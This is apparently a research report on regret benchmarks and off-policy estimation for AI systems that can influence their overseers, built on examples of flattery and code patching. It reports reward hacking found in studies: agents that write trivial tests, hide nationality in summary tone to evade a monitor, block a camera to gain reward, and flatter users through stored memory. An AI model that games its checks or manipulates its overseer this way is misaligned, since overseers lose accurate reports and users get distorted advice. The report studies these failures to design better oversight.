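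Memory across sessions helps a model recognise which users reward flattery and can carry one uncritical answer into later conversations, even though it doesn't by itself give the model credit for later scores. *PersistBench* (2026) uses the term "memory-induced sycophancy" for cases where stored facts about a user's beliefs distort an answer that should not depend on them. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that stored user profiles were associated with more agreement in some models, but not in Llama 4 Scout, perhaps because it built poor profiles.

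Some agents write notes for later use. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tests such agents on 1,600 tasks for a failure in which the agent accepts a user's claim, saves it, and relies on it in a later conversation where it cannot see the original one. The notes are then part of the state that the agent's earlier answers changed.

Memory can also carry an assistant's earlier criticism into later answers. In *Recalling Too Well* (2026), an assistant using the memory system Zep gave sycophantic answers to 24.8% of moral questions if it had earlier supported the user's mistaken view, and to 15.7% if it had pushed back. On science questions, the rates were 8.5% and 3.6%, respectively.

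Removing the model's memory would not reset the overseer, because people remember past conversations. Kirk and colleagues found that giving the model access to earlier chats had no effect on users' ratings. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants felt increasingly understood over three weeks, although the model had no record of earlier conversations.

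## Which comparison a safety guarantee should make

External regret favours patching over fixing because it leaves out how patches affect the code. Policy regret on measured loss favours flattery over honesty because a more lenient customer lowers the measured loss. A better benchmark would include the comparator's effects on the code but hold the customer's standards fixed.

### Five benchmarks

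Let m(s, a, θ) be the measured loss of action a when the world is in state s and the overseer is in state θ. The learner's own actions lead to the states s_t and θ_t in round t. A comparator c, followed from the start, would have led to s_t^c and θ_t^c. If nobody had ever switched the learner on, the overseer would have been in state θ_t^off. Four benchmarks subtract the best comparator's total loss from the learner's, but score the rounds differently:

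| Benchmark | Learner's loss in round t | Comparator's loss in round t |
|---|---|---|
| External regret | m(s_t, a_t, θ_t) | m(s_t, c, θ_t) |
| Policy regret on measured loss | m(s_t, a_t, θ_t) | m(s_t^c, c, θ_t^c) |
| Policy regret, initial judge | m(s_t, a_t, θ_1) | m(s_t^c, c, θ_1) |
| Policy regret, uninfluenced judge | m(s_t, a_t, θ_t^off) | m(s_t^c, c, θ_t^off) |

The last two rescore the learner's own rounds as well, so the ratings that the learner received are not enough to calculate them.

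Another option is to restrict the comparators to a trusted class, which contains only policies that a trusted person might follow. Here the class has one policy for each example, "always fix" for one and "always be honest" for the other. The next table shows policy regret against the trusted class, calculated on measured loss over 1,000 rounds.

| Benchmark | Always patches | Always fixes | Always flatters | Always honest | Verdict |
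|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External regret | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | Wrong on patches |
| Policy regret on measured loss | 399.5 | 0 | 0 | 150 | Wrong on flattery |
| Initial judge | 399.5 | 0 | 100 | 0 | Right on both |
| Uninfluenced judge | 399.5 | 0 | 100 | 0 | Right on both |
| Trusted class | 399.5 | 0 | −150 | 0 | Allows flattery |

The initial and uninfluenced judges agree here because the customer starts strict and stays strict unless the assistant flatters. Both rank the policies correctly but understate the harm of flattery, which has a regret of 300 on the true loss.

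The trusted class limits only how much worse the learner may score than the trusted person. A flattering assistant scores better than the honest person, so it satisfies any such limit. The restriction still helps because honesty's regret falls from 150 to 0, so the guarantee no longer rules honesty out. Combining the trusted class with the initial judge raises the regret of constant flattery to 100. Combining the trusted class with external regret gives constant patching a regret of −100, because in messy code a fix scores worse than a patch.

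None of these benchmarks corrects an overseer who prefers flattery to begin with, as the users in the study by Cheng and colleagues did.

### Christiano's two guarantees

The two guarantees that Christiano distinguishes in *Online guarantees and AI control* differ in a related way. In each round, an agent receives an input x, gives an output y and gets the score f(x, y), where f comes from someone whom the output may already have influenced. Stated exactly, the guarantees are:

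- **Fixed scoring.** For any fixed sequence of inputs and scoring functions, the agent does almost as well as the best algorithm in the comparator class.
- **Responsive scoring.** For any fixed sequence of inputs and of rules that turn an output into a scoring function, the agent does almost as well as the best algorithm in the class.

He remarks in parentheses that fixed scoring seems more useful for AI control, but gives no argument for it. The flattery example suggests one. Under fixed scoring, an agent gains nothing over the comparators by making the customer lenient, because the same lenient customer scores them. Responsive scoring requires the agent to match a comparator that succeeds by changing the customer.

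However, both guarantees hold the sequence of inputs fixed, so neither accounts for the damage that a patch does to the next round's code. Scoring on fixed inputs, which this report calls external regret, favours the patch. Christiano's reason for caution applies to changes in the overseer, but a guarantee that covers the patch example must also let the inputs change in response to the model's actions.

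### Reward functions that the AI can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* addresses which version of a person should judge an AI that changes that person. Its model, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, adds a set of cognitive states to the usual states and actions. A cognitive state θ covers whatever affects the person's judgement, including beliefs, moods and wants, and each θ has its own reward function R_θ. An action can change both the world and the person, with transition probabilities T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

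A problem is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal under every cognitive state the person could reach. In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob rates the theories at −100 now but would rate them at +100 if he came to believe them. If the AI maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives in each round, it will convert him whenever it has three or more rounds.

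In the flattery example, honesty has the lower loss under both strict and lenient standards, but flattery still gets the higher total rating from the customer. The paper notes that maximizing this total can select a different policy from one that every version of the person considers best.

The paper's eight objectives differ mainly in who judges each round:

| Objective | Judge of round t | Choice in the flattery example | Main weakness |
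|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person in round t | Flattery | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Honesty, then flattery in the last round | Ignores objections from earlier selves |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Honesty | Can lock in early views |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | Honesty | Gives no credit for helping people improve |
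| Constrained real-time reward | The person in round t, whose development the AI must not alter | Honesty | Often permits little but inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person in round t, one round at a time | Honesty | Allows influence that pays at once |
| Privileged reward | One standard chosen as correct | Honesty | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every standard the person could reach | Honesty | Often permits only inaction |

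Final reward is especially easy to exploit. If the assistant is honest for 999 rounds and then flatters once, the customer ends up lenient and judges the whole run to have a loss of about 50 instead of 300. The paper compares this objective with the usual method of training language models on human feedback, in which people judge an answer after reading it.

Evaluating an AI by fixed standards doesn't stop it from changing people either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek badly wants to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that maximises his initial reward pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. Changing his standards doesn't in itself raise the AI's reward, but it changes them as a side effect of giving him what he first wanted. The natural shifts reward has the same flaw, because Derek would still want to be a poet if the AI did nothing.

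Myopic reward is close to external regret. The paper's example against myopic reward is clickbait, which raises a reader's engagement today but erodes their trust later. A recommender that looks one step ahead always chooses clickbait, while one that looks further ahead does not.

ParetoUD is the paper's own proposal. A policy qualifies only if every reachable version of the person considers it at least as good as having no AI. The AI must follow a qualifying policy such that no other qualifying policy is better for one version without being worse for another. In Bob's case, only inaction qualifies.

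### Does a frozen judge block learning?

Good advice can also change what people value, and an initial judge does not count that as a benefit. Suppose a customer finds figures tiresome at first, and assigns a loss of 0.2 to a comment without figures and 0.4 to one with them. Fifty comments with figures are enough to teach the customer to understand cash flow, and they then assign a loss of 0.6 to a comment without figures and 0.1 to one with them.

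| Benchmark | Total loss, never figures | Total loss, always figures |
|---|---|---|
| Policy regret on measured loss | 200 | 115 |
| Initial judge | 200 | 400 |
| Uninfluenced judge, no other source of learning | 200 | 400 |
| Uninfluenced judge, customer takes a course after round 200 | 520 | 160 |

The uninfluenced judge therefore answers the objection when people learn from something other than the AI, but it too blocks learning when they can learn only from the AI.

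Policy regret on measured loss favours teaching for the same reason it favours flattery. In both cases the assistant scores worse for a while and then receives better ratings from a customer it has changed. The 2024 paper makes this point by keeping the mathematical structure of Bob's example and changing the story so that the influence seems desirable. A formula that uses only losses and transitions cannot distinguish the two cases.

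One reply is to hold fixed what the customer wants but let their beliefs change. The customer wanted a business that survives, and learned that cash flow matters to survival. The paper considers it reasonable not to count a change of belief as a change of reward, and suggests that a judge with correct beliefs could evaluate every round. That judge would favour figures from the start. But somebody has to decide which beliefs are correct and how to tell beliefs from preferences, and the paper argues that methods for learning preferences do not separate the two.

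The initial judge could also evaluate the change itself. A customer may dislike figures and still want to become someone who understands them. The paper's model lets people express such wishes only indirectly, so the paper suggests extending it to let a reward function score a move from one reward function to another. This would permit teaching that people ask for, but not teaching they appreciate only later.

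ParetoUD permits some teaching without such a request. If the untaught customer would assign a loss of 0.5 to getting no comment at all, even they prefer comments with figures to nothing, so the assistant may include figures. If they would assign it a loss of 0.3, the assistant may not include figures.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reject a fixed standard. They cite research showing that people form preferences through action, tools and even researchers' questions, and conclude that any system people use regularly will shape what they want. Schools and public health campaigns do so deliberately. Kanwal and Tran would therefore regulate the direction of change in preferences, requiring among other things that people endorse the change on reflection and that it rest on good evidence. This deals with the objection but does not yet supply a benchmark, because a flattered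 customer's endorsement may itself be a product of the flattery.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, leave the judge's standards alone and change what training rewards. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training gives an action no credit for later rewards, so the agent chooses the action with the highest value of

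r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a)

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's opinion of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must form this opinion without observing what the action leads to.

In the terms used here, this is external regret on a score that includes a forecast, much like Christiano's U. As with U, the agent chooses the fix in the patch example if the overseer foresees enough of the damage. In the flattery example, it stays honest as long as the overseer doesn't count future leniency as a benefit.

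Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, in a formal sense based on causal diagrams. It still has an incentive to control the current approval, for example by persuading the overseer that an action will turn out well.

#### Three experiments

The experiments compare MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same rewards. The first two use Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash.

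In the programming environment, the model writes tests for a task and then writes code to pass them. Another model scores the tests for correctness but not coverage. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that its code could easily pass. It got a higher measured reward than the model trained with MONA, but its code did worse on held-out tests.

In the loan environment, the model rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality, then decides using only the rewritten text. The data are biased so that nationality always predicts the right decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Changing only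 the nationality greatly reduced its accuracy. The MONA agent was unaffected, and its score was about the best possible without using nationality.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and get twice the reward. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera, but agents trained with MONA did not. When Farquhar and colleagues made the approval noisier, the agent had to plan further ahead to solve the task. Even with a lot of noise, the agent could solve the task without blocking the camera at some planning horizon.

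#### Approval that depends on outcomes

The protection disappears if approval depends on what happens next. In one version of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model completed each episode, and the copy's result served as the approval. The agent again learned to hide nationality in its summaries, this time to steer the frozen copy.

A theorem in the same paper has a similar weakness. If approval equals the reward an expert would go on to collect, a perfectly optimised MONA agent earns at least as much as the expert, which is a trusted-class guarantee with no regret. But suppose the expert is always honest and approval is a forecast of the ratings the expert will receive. After a flattering comment, the expert's next honest comment has a loss of 0.05 instead of 0.3. With a strict customer, the total loss over the two rounds is then 0.45 for flattery and 0.6 for honesty; with a lenient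 one, the totals are 0.2 and 0.35. The agent therefore flatters every time, and the theorem still holds because the agent's ratings are better than the expert's. To avoid this, the overseer must forecast whether a comment will help the customer, not how the customer will rate the next one.

#### Cost, limits and replication

MONA gives up strategies that the overseer can't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it could have produced AlphaGo's move 37, which baffled expert Go players until it proved brilliant. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, in which developers could still detect and correct reward hacking.

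It also does nothing to prevent hacks that pay off in a single step, for which the paper's example is sycophancy. It does not guarantee that an agent avoids longer hacks either, because a sequence of individually approved actions may together form a hack.

The later evidence is thin. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reran the simplest version of that experiment. For agents trained with a neural network, he relied on the original team's released results, in which ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of cases and MONA in none. His contribution was to replace exact approval with simple classifiers trained on examples. The best run never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under exact approval, and Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. He also used at most 3,072 training steps,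 compared with about a million in the original, and ran most settings only once.

### What each benchmark needs

External regret is the easiest to measure because the overseer can score several possible actions in the same situation without running the alternatives. It is a sound basis for a guarantee if the learner hardly affects later inputs, or if the scores already include those effects accurately, as MONA requires.

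Policy regret on measured loss requires a separate run for each comparator, with its own copy of the code base or its own group of customers. It is appropriate when the learner can affect the world but not how it is scored. A coding agent graded by hidden tests it cannot read or edit may meet this condition, but an assistant rated by its own users does not, because it can influence how they rate it.

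Using the initial judge requires the same separate runs and someone to score them by the standards that applied at the start. A developer could score them with a frozen model trained on early ratings, but that model would have to judge situations that nobody had rated. Even the early ratings depend on how the developer asks for them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested two changes to the wording of a question about preferences. One improved the reward function learned from the answers, and the other had no consistent effect. The initial judge suits short deployments in which the overseer understands the task and has little left to learn.

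Over longer periods the uninfluenced judge is better, since standards also change for reasons unrelated to the model. This comparison requires people who have never used the model but have otherwise lived through the same events. Such people become harder to find as the model spreads, and they may hear its advice second-hand from colleagues. The 2024 paper acknowledges that it can be hard to say what "no AI" means in practice.

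The trusted class requires a record of what a trusted person would do, and that person's results must be good enough to serve as a standard. Plaut and colleagues set the same condition for the mentor in their work. A class of one or two policies needs only one or two extra runs.

A company could combine the last two benchmarks to check its business-plan assistant. It would randomly assign some customers to the assistant and others to honest human advisers, then ask people who had used neither to rate the advice. If these raters were as strict as the customers were at first, constant flattery would have a loss of 0.4 per comment and honesty 0.3, however lenient the assistant's own customers had become. If the raters liked flattery, the company would have to look at results that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as how many of the businesses survived.

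## Estimating policy regret from deployment logs

Running each comparator separately takes a lot of resources, but most developers already have records of how their systems behaved in use. Off-policy evaluation uses records produced by one policy, called the logging policy, to estimate how a different policy would have done. The log contains the learner's total loss, but policy regret also requires the loss a comparator would have had if followed from the start, which the log doesn't contain.

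An estimate is still possible if the logging policy sometimes acted as the comparator would have for long enough that earlier, different actions no longer affected the losses.

### Reweighting single rounds

Let μ(a) be the probability that the logging policy takes action a, and π(a) the probability that the comparator takes it. Importance weighting estimates the comparator's average loss over n rounds as

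(1/n) Σ [π(a_t) / μ(a_t)] ℓ_t

The estimate gives more weight to actions that the comparator favours and none to actions that it never takes. EXP3 uses the same method when it divides a loss by the probability of the action. If past actions don't affect the losses, the estimate is right on average, as long as the logging policy has some chance of taking every action that the comparator might take.

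Suppose the coding agent in the patch example chose between fixes and patches evenly at random. The code was then clean in half the rounds and messy in the other half, and the estimates for the two constant policies are:

Always fix: ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.55

Always patch: ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.7 = 0.45

The true losses are 0.3 for always fixing and 0.7 for always patching, and a longer log would not bring the estimates any closer to them. The estimates measure the loss from a single fix or patch in a history of random choices, which is the baseline for external regret. The logging agent loses 0.5 per round, so its external regret is 0.05 per round relative to patching, and its policy regret is 0.2 per round relative to always fixing.

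*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) applies single-round weighting to 23 sessions with a health coach built on a language model. The paper treats each turn as a separate decision and does not claim an unbiased estimate of long-run value.

### Reweighting windows of rounds

If the loss depends on the current action and the m before it, the estimator has to check all m + 1 actions. The weight in round t becomes a product:

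w_t = Π π(a_k) / μ(a_k), for k from t − m to t

In the patch example, m is 1. For "always fix", a fix that follows another fix has a weight of 4, and every other round has a weight of 0. The rounds with a weight of 4 make up a quarter of the log and have a loss of 0.3, so the estimate is ¼ × 4 × 0.3 = 0.3. The estimate for "always patch" is 0.7. Over 1,000 rounds, the standard errors are about 0.02 for "always fix" and 0.05 for "always patch", because the number of rounds with nonzero weight varies by chance. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of rounds would remove this error here, but in general it introduces a small bias.

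Each additional round of memory halves the usable share of an evenly random log:

| Memory m | Share usable for each constant policy | Expected windows in 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 5,000 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 1,250 |
| 10 | 1/2,048 | 5 |

With m = 10, there is about a 9% chance that 10,000 rounds contain no run of eleven fixes. The usable share shrinks as the number of available actions grows. With ten equally likely actions, it is 1/1,000 even at m = 2.

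### Doubly robust estimation

Instead of reweighting, a developer could fit a model that predicts losses and ask it about the comparator. This direct method has less random error, but any mistake in the model goes straight into the estimate. Doubly robust estimation starts from the model's prediction and uses the weights to correct it:

L̂ + (1/n) Σ w_t (ℓ_t − ℓ̂_t)

Here L̂ is the predicted average loss of the comparator, and ℓ̂_t is the predicted loss in logged round t. *Doubly Robust Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the single-decision version.

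If the model predicts 0.4 for a fix that follows a fix and the true loss is 0.3, the correction averages −0.1 and brings the estimate back to 0.3. The weights multiply an error of 0.1 instead of a loss of 0.3, so the standard error over 1,000 rounds falls from about 0.02 to 0.007.

Suppose that the developer believes the agent chose evenly, but it actually made fixes 60% of the time. Importance weighting alone gives 0.43 for "always fix". If the model's predictions are right, the correction is zero and the doubly robust estimate is still 0.3. If the model instead predicts 0.4, the estimate is about 0.26. The doubly robust method protects against either mistake alone but not both together. Wrong probabilities are a realistic problem. The health coach's developers had to reconstruct theirs afterward, with an average calibration error of 0.157 for the choice of tool and 0.050 for the choice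 of style.

Jiang and Li extended the method to sequences of decisions in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015). Their estimator works backwards from the last step:

V_t = V̂(s_t) + ρ_t [ℓ_t + V_{t+1} − Q̂(s_t, a_t)]

Here ρ_t is the ratio of the two policies' probabilities at step t. Q̂ is the model's estimate of the total remaining loss after action a_t in state s_t, and V̂ is the same estimate when the comparator chooses the action. The ratios still multiply over the steps, but their product now scales only the model's errors.

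### Reweighting states instead of histories

Windows are of little use when effects last a long time. If the past matters only through a recorded state, however, the estimator doesn't need matching histories. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, weight each round by

w(s) × π(a | s) / μ(a | s), where w(s) = d_π(s) / d_μ(s)

As before, d_π(s) is the long-run share of rounds that policy π spends in state s.

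Suppose a fix now cleans messy code only one time in ten. An agent that always fixes still ends up with clean code and a loss of 0.3 per round, but under the random logging policy the code is clean in only 1/11 of rounds. The window estimator needs 44 fixes in a row to be 99% sure that the code is clean, and only about one window in 18 trillion contains such a run. The state-based estimator can use every round in which a fix is made in clean code, and one round in 22 is of this kind.

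It can also find the weights without ever running "always fix". A typical set of 22 logged rounds looks like this:

| State and action | Rounds | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, fix | 1 | Clean |
| Clean, patch | 1 | Messy |
| Messy, fix | 10 | Clean once, messy nine times |
| Messy, patch | 10 | Messy |

In the long run, the number of times a policy arrives in a state equals the number of rounds it spends there. For "always fix", each logged fix has an action ratio of 2 and each patch a ratio of 0. The weighted number of arrivals in clean code is therefore 2w(clean) + 2w(messy), and the weighted number of rounds in clean code is 2w(clean). These are equal only if w(messy) = 0. The state weights must average 1 over the log, so w(clean) = 11. A fix in clean code then has a total weight of 2 × 11 = 22, and the estimate is 0.3.

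When there are too many states to list, Liu, Tang and colleagues search for the weights with a minimax loss function. *Statistically Efficient Advantage Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning in Infinite Horizons* (2022) uses a discounted version, in which later visits to a state count for less. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) combines state weights with an estimate of long-run loss, so the result is accurate if either part is.

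In place of a short memory, these methods assume that the recorded state includes everything through which the past affects the losses, and that the transition rules stay the same. The log must also contain every combination of state and action that the comparator would reach. If the developer doesn't record whether the code is clean or messy, the estimator has only one state and again estimates the single-round quantity.

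### Switchback experiments

*Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) points out that the logging policy has a large effect on accuracy even when the estimator is fixed. A developer who can choose how the system acts should therefore hold each action for a while. One way to do this is a switchback experiment, in which one unit, such as a code base, alternates between two treatments at random times.

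*Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) gives the example of a ride-hailing platform with a new pricing algorithm. Testing it on half the drivers in a city would change the behaviour of the other half, so platforms switch the whole city back and forth between the old and new algorithms. Bojinov and colleagues assume that a treatment affects outcomes for at most m further rounds, the memory bound used earlier. Their window estimator counts a round only if the same treatment was also in force for the previous m rounds, and discards the rest because effects of the other treatment may have carried over. They treat the outcome of every possible treatment sequence as fixed in advance, as Arora and colleagues do for the adversary's loss functions, so the only randomness is in the assignment of treatments.

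Coin flips should be far enough apart to leave many windows with only one treatment, but frequent enough to give many independent comparisons. The design with the lowest worst-case variance flips a fair coin every m rounds, but makes the first and last blocks twice as long. With 12 rounds and m = 2, the flips come in rounds 1, 5, 7 and 9. A window of m + 1 rounds then spans at most two blocks, so it has at least a one in four chance of containing only a given treatment. At m = 10, this makes a quarter of the data usable for each treatment, compared with 1/2,048 when the coin is flipped every round. At m = 1, the best design flips a coin in nearly every round, so the random log in the patch example was already close to ideal.

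A switchback experiment is the experimental counterpart of mini-batching. In mini-batching, the blocks must grow with T because the learner has to limit its losses while it learns. An experimenter needs only a precise estimate and accepts using the worse treatment about half the time, so the block length depends on m alone.

Many effects fade gradually instead of stopping after m rounds. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) shows that when effects fade exponentially, the error of a standard switchback cannot shrink faster than T^(−1/3). Discarding data from a burn-in period after each switch improves this to about √(log T / T). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, these rates give errors of 0.01 and 0.004.

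*Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) divides the total effect of a treatment into an instantaneous part and a carry-over part. For a patch compared with a fix, these parts are −0.1 and +0.5, which add to the long-run difference of +0.4. The paper also warns that other experiments running at the same time can bias the result, and it uses results from earlier experiments to choose block lengths.

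Slow user reactions also limit these experiments. If users again take a week to adjust and the company flips a coin once a week, it gets about 13 usable weeks per year for each version.

### Language models and agents

For a language model, an action is a whole answer, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a new model gives every token in a 200-token answer a probability 5% higher than the old model did, the importance weight, which is the ratio of the two answer probabilities, is about 17,000. Agents take many such actions in sequence. Liu, Xiong and colleagues found that these ratios spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude on four agent benchmarks (*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, 2026).

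#### Single answers

Stabilising extreme weights doesn't solve the problem. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) tested a stabilising method on 4,961 prompts and five policies. The method raised the effective sample size (the number of equally weighted records that would be as informative) from under 1% of the log to over 80%, but importance weighting still ordered pairs of policies correctly only 47% of the time, about as often as guessing.

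They explain this with a lower limit on the standard error. Suppose the new policy gives a proportion α of its answers in some region, the logging policy gave a proportion β there, and the scores in that region vary with a standard deviation of at least σ. With n records, the standard error is at least

σα / √(βn)

times a factor for differences between the two policies within the region. With α = 0.9, σ = 0.3 and 5,000 records, this limit is 0.005 if β is 70% and 0.038 if β is 1%. No adjustment of the weights can get below it.

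Developers can usually avoid this limit by running the new model on the logged prompts and having a cheaper model judge the answers. Landesberg and Narayan calibrate such a judge on a small set of expensive labels. This direct method ordered 94.4% of pairs correctly, and a doubly robust version 94.1%. For each policy, they also use a few expensive labels to check whether the judge's average error is zero. A deliberately unhelpful policy failed the check because the calibrated judge overrated it by 0.31. However, the expensive labels came from GPT-5, so the experiment measures agreement with a stronger model rather than with people.

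*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) uses human preferences. It gives an old, labelled answer more weight the closer its meaning is to the new model's answers, instead of using probability ratios. These weights then correct the scores of a panel of small judge models. The table gives the average error in a model's estimated win rate on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of answers, when the judges decide by majority vote.

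| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 0.414 | 0.272 |
| Doubly robust | 0.130 | 0.093 |
| Judges corrected by their average error on old answers | 0.124 | 0.108 |
| OTROPE | 0.029 | 0.013 |

Xiang and colleagues had no access to token probabilities, so they approximated the ratios for the first two methods. OTROPE's advantage was smaller on RewardBench 2, a second collection of human preferences, where its error for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 0.088, compared with 0.125 for doubly robust estimation.

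All these methods evaluate the new model on prompts that people wrote while using a different model, so they estimate the baseline in external regret. Xiang and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations to future work.

#### Agents over many steps

To estimate policy regret, an evaluator has to evaluate the comparator on the history its own actions would have produced. Liu, Xiong and colleagues train a model of the environment on logged episodes and let the new agent act in it, one step at a time. In six tests, the mean rank correlation between estimated and actual performance was 0.82 for this method, 0.48 for a version of importance weighting that divides by the sum of the weights, −0.15 for doubly robust estimation and −0.61 for plain importance weighting.

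The evidence is limited. Five of the six tests ranked only five policies each, and one correlation, 0.67, has a 95% interval from −0.91 to 1. Most of the policies were the same agent with different amounts of random action mixed in, which may be easier to rank than different agents. Calculating regret also requires the size of the losses, which even a correct ranking doesn't provide. A model of the environment can reproduce a reaction, such as customers losing trust, only if the log contains similar cases or the model generalises correctly to new ones.

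### What the log cannot settle

Some gaps remain however large the log is. If the coding agent never made two fixes in a row, the log contains no example of a fix made in code that an earlier fix had left clean, so estimating the loss of such a fix requires an assumption.

The later records in a random log can also be less informative than the early ones. In the variant where each patch adds 0.001 to every later loss, up to a ceiling of 0.5, an agent that chooses at random makes its 500th patch after about 1,000 rounds. From then on, a fix has a loss of 0.8 and a patch 0.7, whatever the agent did in the previous round. Reweighting these later records cannot recover the loss of 0.3 that always fixing from the start would have had, so the developer would need a fresh copy of the code base to measure it.

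#### Unrecorded states of the user or overseer

Users often choose a model for reasons that also affect how they rate it. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, give the example of a reader who likes concise prose, picks a model known for it, and rates its summaries highly. A difference in average ratings between models would then partly reflect differences between their readers. They show that a small experiment with randomly assigned models, combined with rerunning the models on stored inputs, is enough to recover each model's value. The large log can then reduce random error.

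Their benchmarks suggest that doubly robust corrections can increase error when the experiment is small. In a summarisation task, the correction reduced the error of a scoring model trained on the log from 0.048 to 0.039. But it increased the error of a model trained only on the experiment from 0.084 to 0.161, because the correction was noisy with so few random assignments.

The theorem also assumes that, given the recorded input and the choice of model, the user's hidden state doesn't affect the output. Jin and Syrgkanis say this assumption fails in repeated or adaptive interaction, where earlier exchanges shape what the model produces. Those are the deployments in which policy regret and external regret differ.

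#### Logs from a learner that was adapting

Most deployed systems change in response to the feedback that the log records. Suppose an action's loss is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a learner tries the action a second time only if the first loss was 0. The action's average recorded loss is 1 if the first loss was 1, and 0.25 in expectation if it was 0, so its expected value is 0.625. This is higher than the true mean of 0.5 because the learner never retries the action after a first loss of 1.

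Importance weighting with the recorded probabilities removes this bias, but the usual confidence intervals can still be wrong. *Post-Contextual-Bandit Inference* (2021) found that standard 95% intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time, and restored the correct rate by adjusting for how the variance changes as the learner adapts. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (2019) reweights the data for the same purpose. Its method requires known action probabilities, and it leaves changing conditions to later work. *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (2026) fits a simulator to the log and includes the simulator's error in the interval. It can also evaluate policies that learn. These corrections are for bandit problems, in which actions don't affect later losses, so they don't account for carry-over.

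An adapting learner also stops producing the data its developer needs. When Hedge runs for 1,000 rounds in the patch example, the probability of two fixes in a row falls from 1/4 to about 1/1,800. The log contains about 52 such pairs, compared with 250 in an evenly random log, and nearly all come from the early rounds.

#### Scores from an overseer whom the learner has influenced

In the flattery example, if the log was made by choosing honesty or flattery at random with equal probability, windows of two rounds give estimates of 0.3 for constant honesty and 0.15 for constant flattery. Both are correct for measured loss, which is lower for flattery. To find out what a strict customer thinks, the developer can restrict the estimates to comments that follow an honest one, which gives 0.3 for honesty and 0.4 for flattery.

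This works because leniency lasts only one round and the assistant was honest half the time. If the assistant had always flattered customers, nearly every rating in the log would come from a lenient customer. The developer would then have to show the stored comments to people the assistant had not influenced.

### Intervals and bounds

If the assumptions hold, the developer can measure how uncertain an estimate is. Bojinov and colleagues give an exact test of whether a treatment had any effect. If the treatment had no effect in any round, the outcomes would have been the same under any assignment. The developer can therefore redraw the coin flips many times while keeping the recorded outcomes, and count how often the resulting difference is at least as large as the observed one. Bojinov and colleagues also derive confidence intervals for the average effect. In long experiments, these intervals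 are conservative, meaning at least as wide as they need to be.

A confidence interval accounts for random error, but not for a wrong assumption about memory. With a million rounds of the random patch log, the single-round estimate for "always fix" has a 95% interval of roughly 0.549 to 0.551, but the true value is 0.3.

The number of comparators also affects the regret estimate, because policy regret is measured against the best one. Suppose a thousand comparators are equally good and each one's estimated loss has an independent standard error of 0.02. The lowest estimate will be about 0.065 too low, so the learner's regret will look about 0.065 too high. An interval that covers all thousand comparators at once has to extend about 4.1 standard errors either way, instead of the 2 needed for a single comparator.

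Where data are missing, the developer can calculate the range of values consistent with the log, an approach statisticians call partial identification. Suppose a comparator rewrites a module every hundredth round and makes fixes otherwise, and the log contains no rewrites. If a rewrite affects only its own round and the next, the losses in two of every hundred rounds are unknown but lie between 0 and 1. The other 98 rounds have an average loss of 0.3, so the comparator's overall average is between 0.294 and 0.314. The logging agent lost 0.5 per round, so its policy regret against this comparator is between 0.186 and 0.206. If a rewrite affects its own round and the next ten, the range widens to between 0.123 and 0.233. If the effects never fade, the log gives no useful bound.

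Single-round estimates can also give a range for policy regret if the environment reacts weakly. Policy regret per round is then within ε of external regret, where ε is the limit on reactions introduced earlier. For example, if external regret is 0.05 and ε is 0.02, policy regret is between 0.03 and 0.07. In the patch example ε is 0.5, so the range is too wide to be useful.

### What a developer would have to log

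To estimate policy regret later, a developer would have to record:

- the probability of each action at the time the system chose it, or, for a language model, the token probabilities, model version and sampling settings;
- the order of all actions, with a lasting identifier for each customer or code base, so that an analyst can reconstruct windows;
- the full input to each decision, and regular snapshots of anything the system can change, such as the code, its stored memories and its training data;
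- every update to the system, with the feedback that led to it;
- the times of all switches between versions, how the developer chose them, and any other experiments running at the same time;
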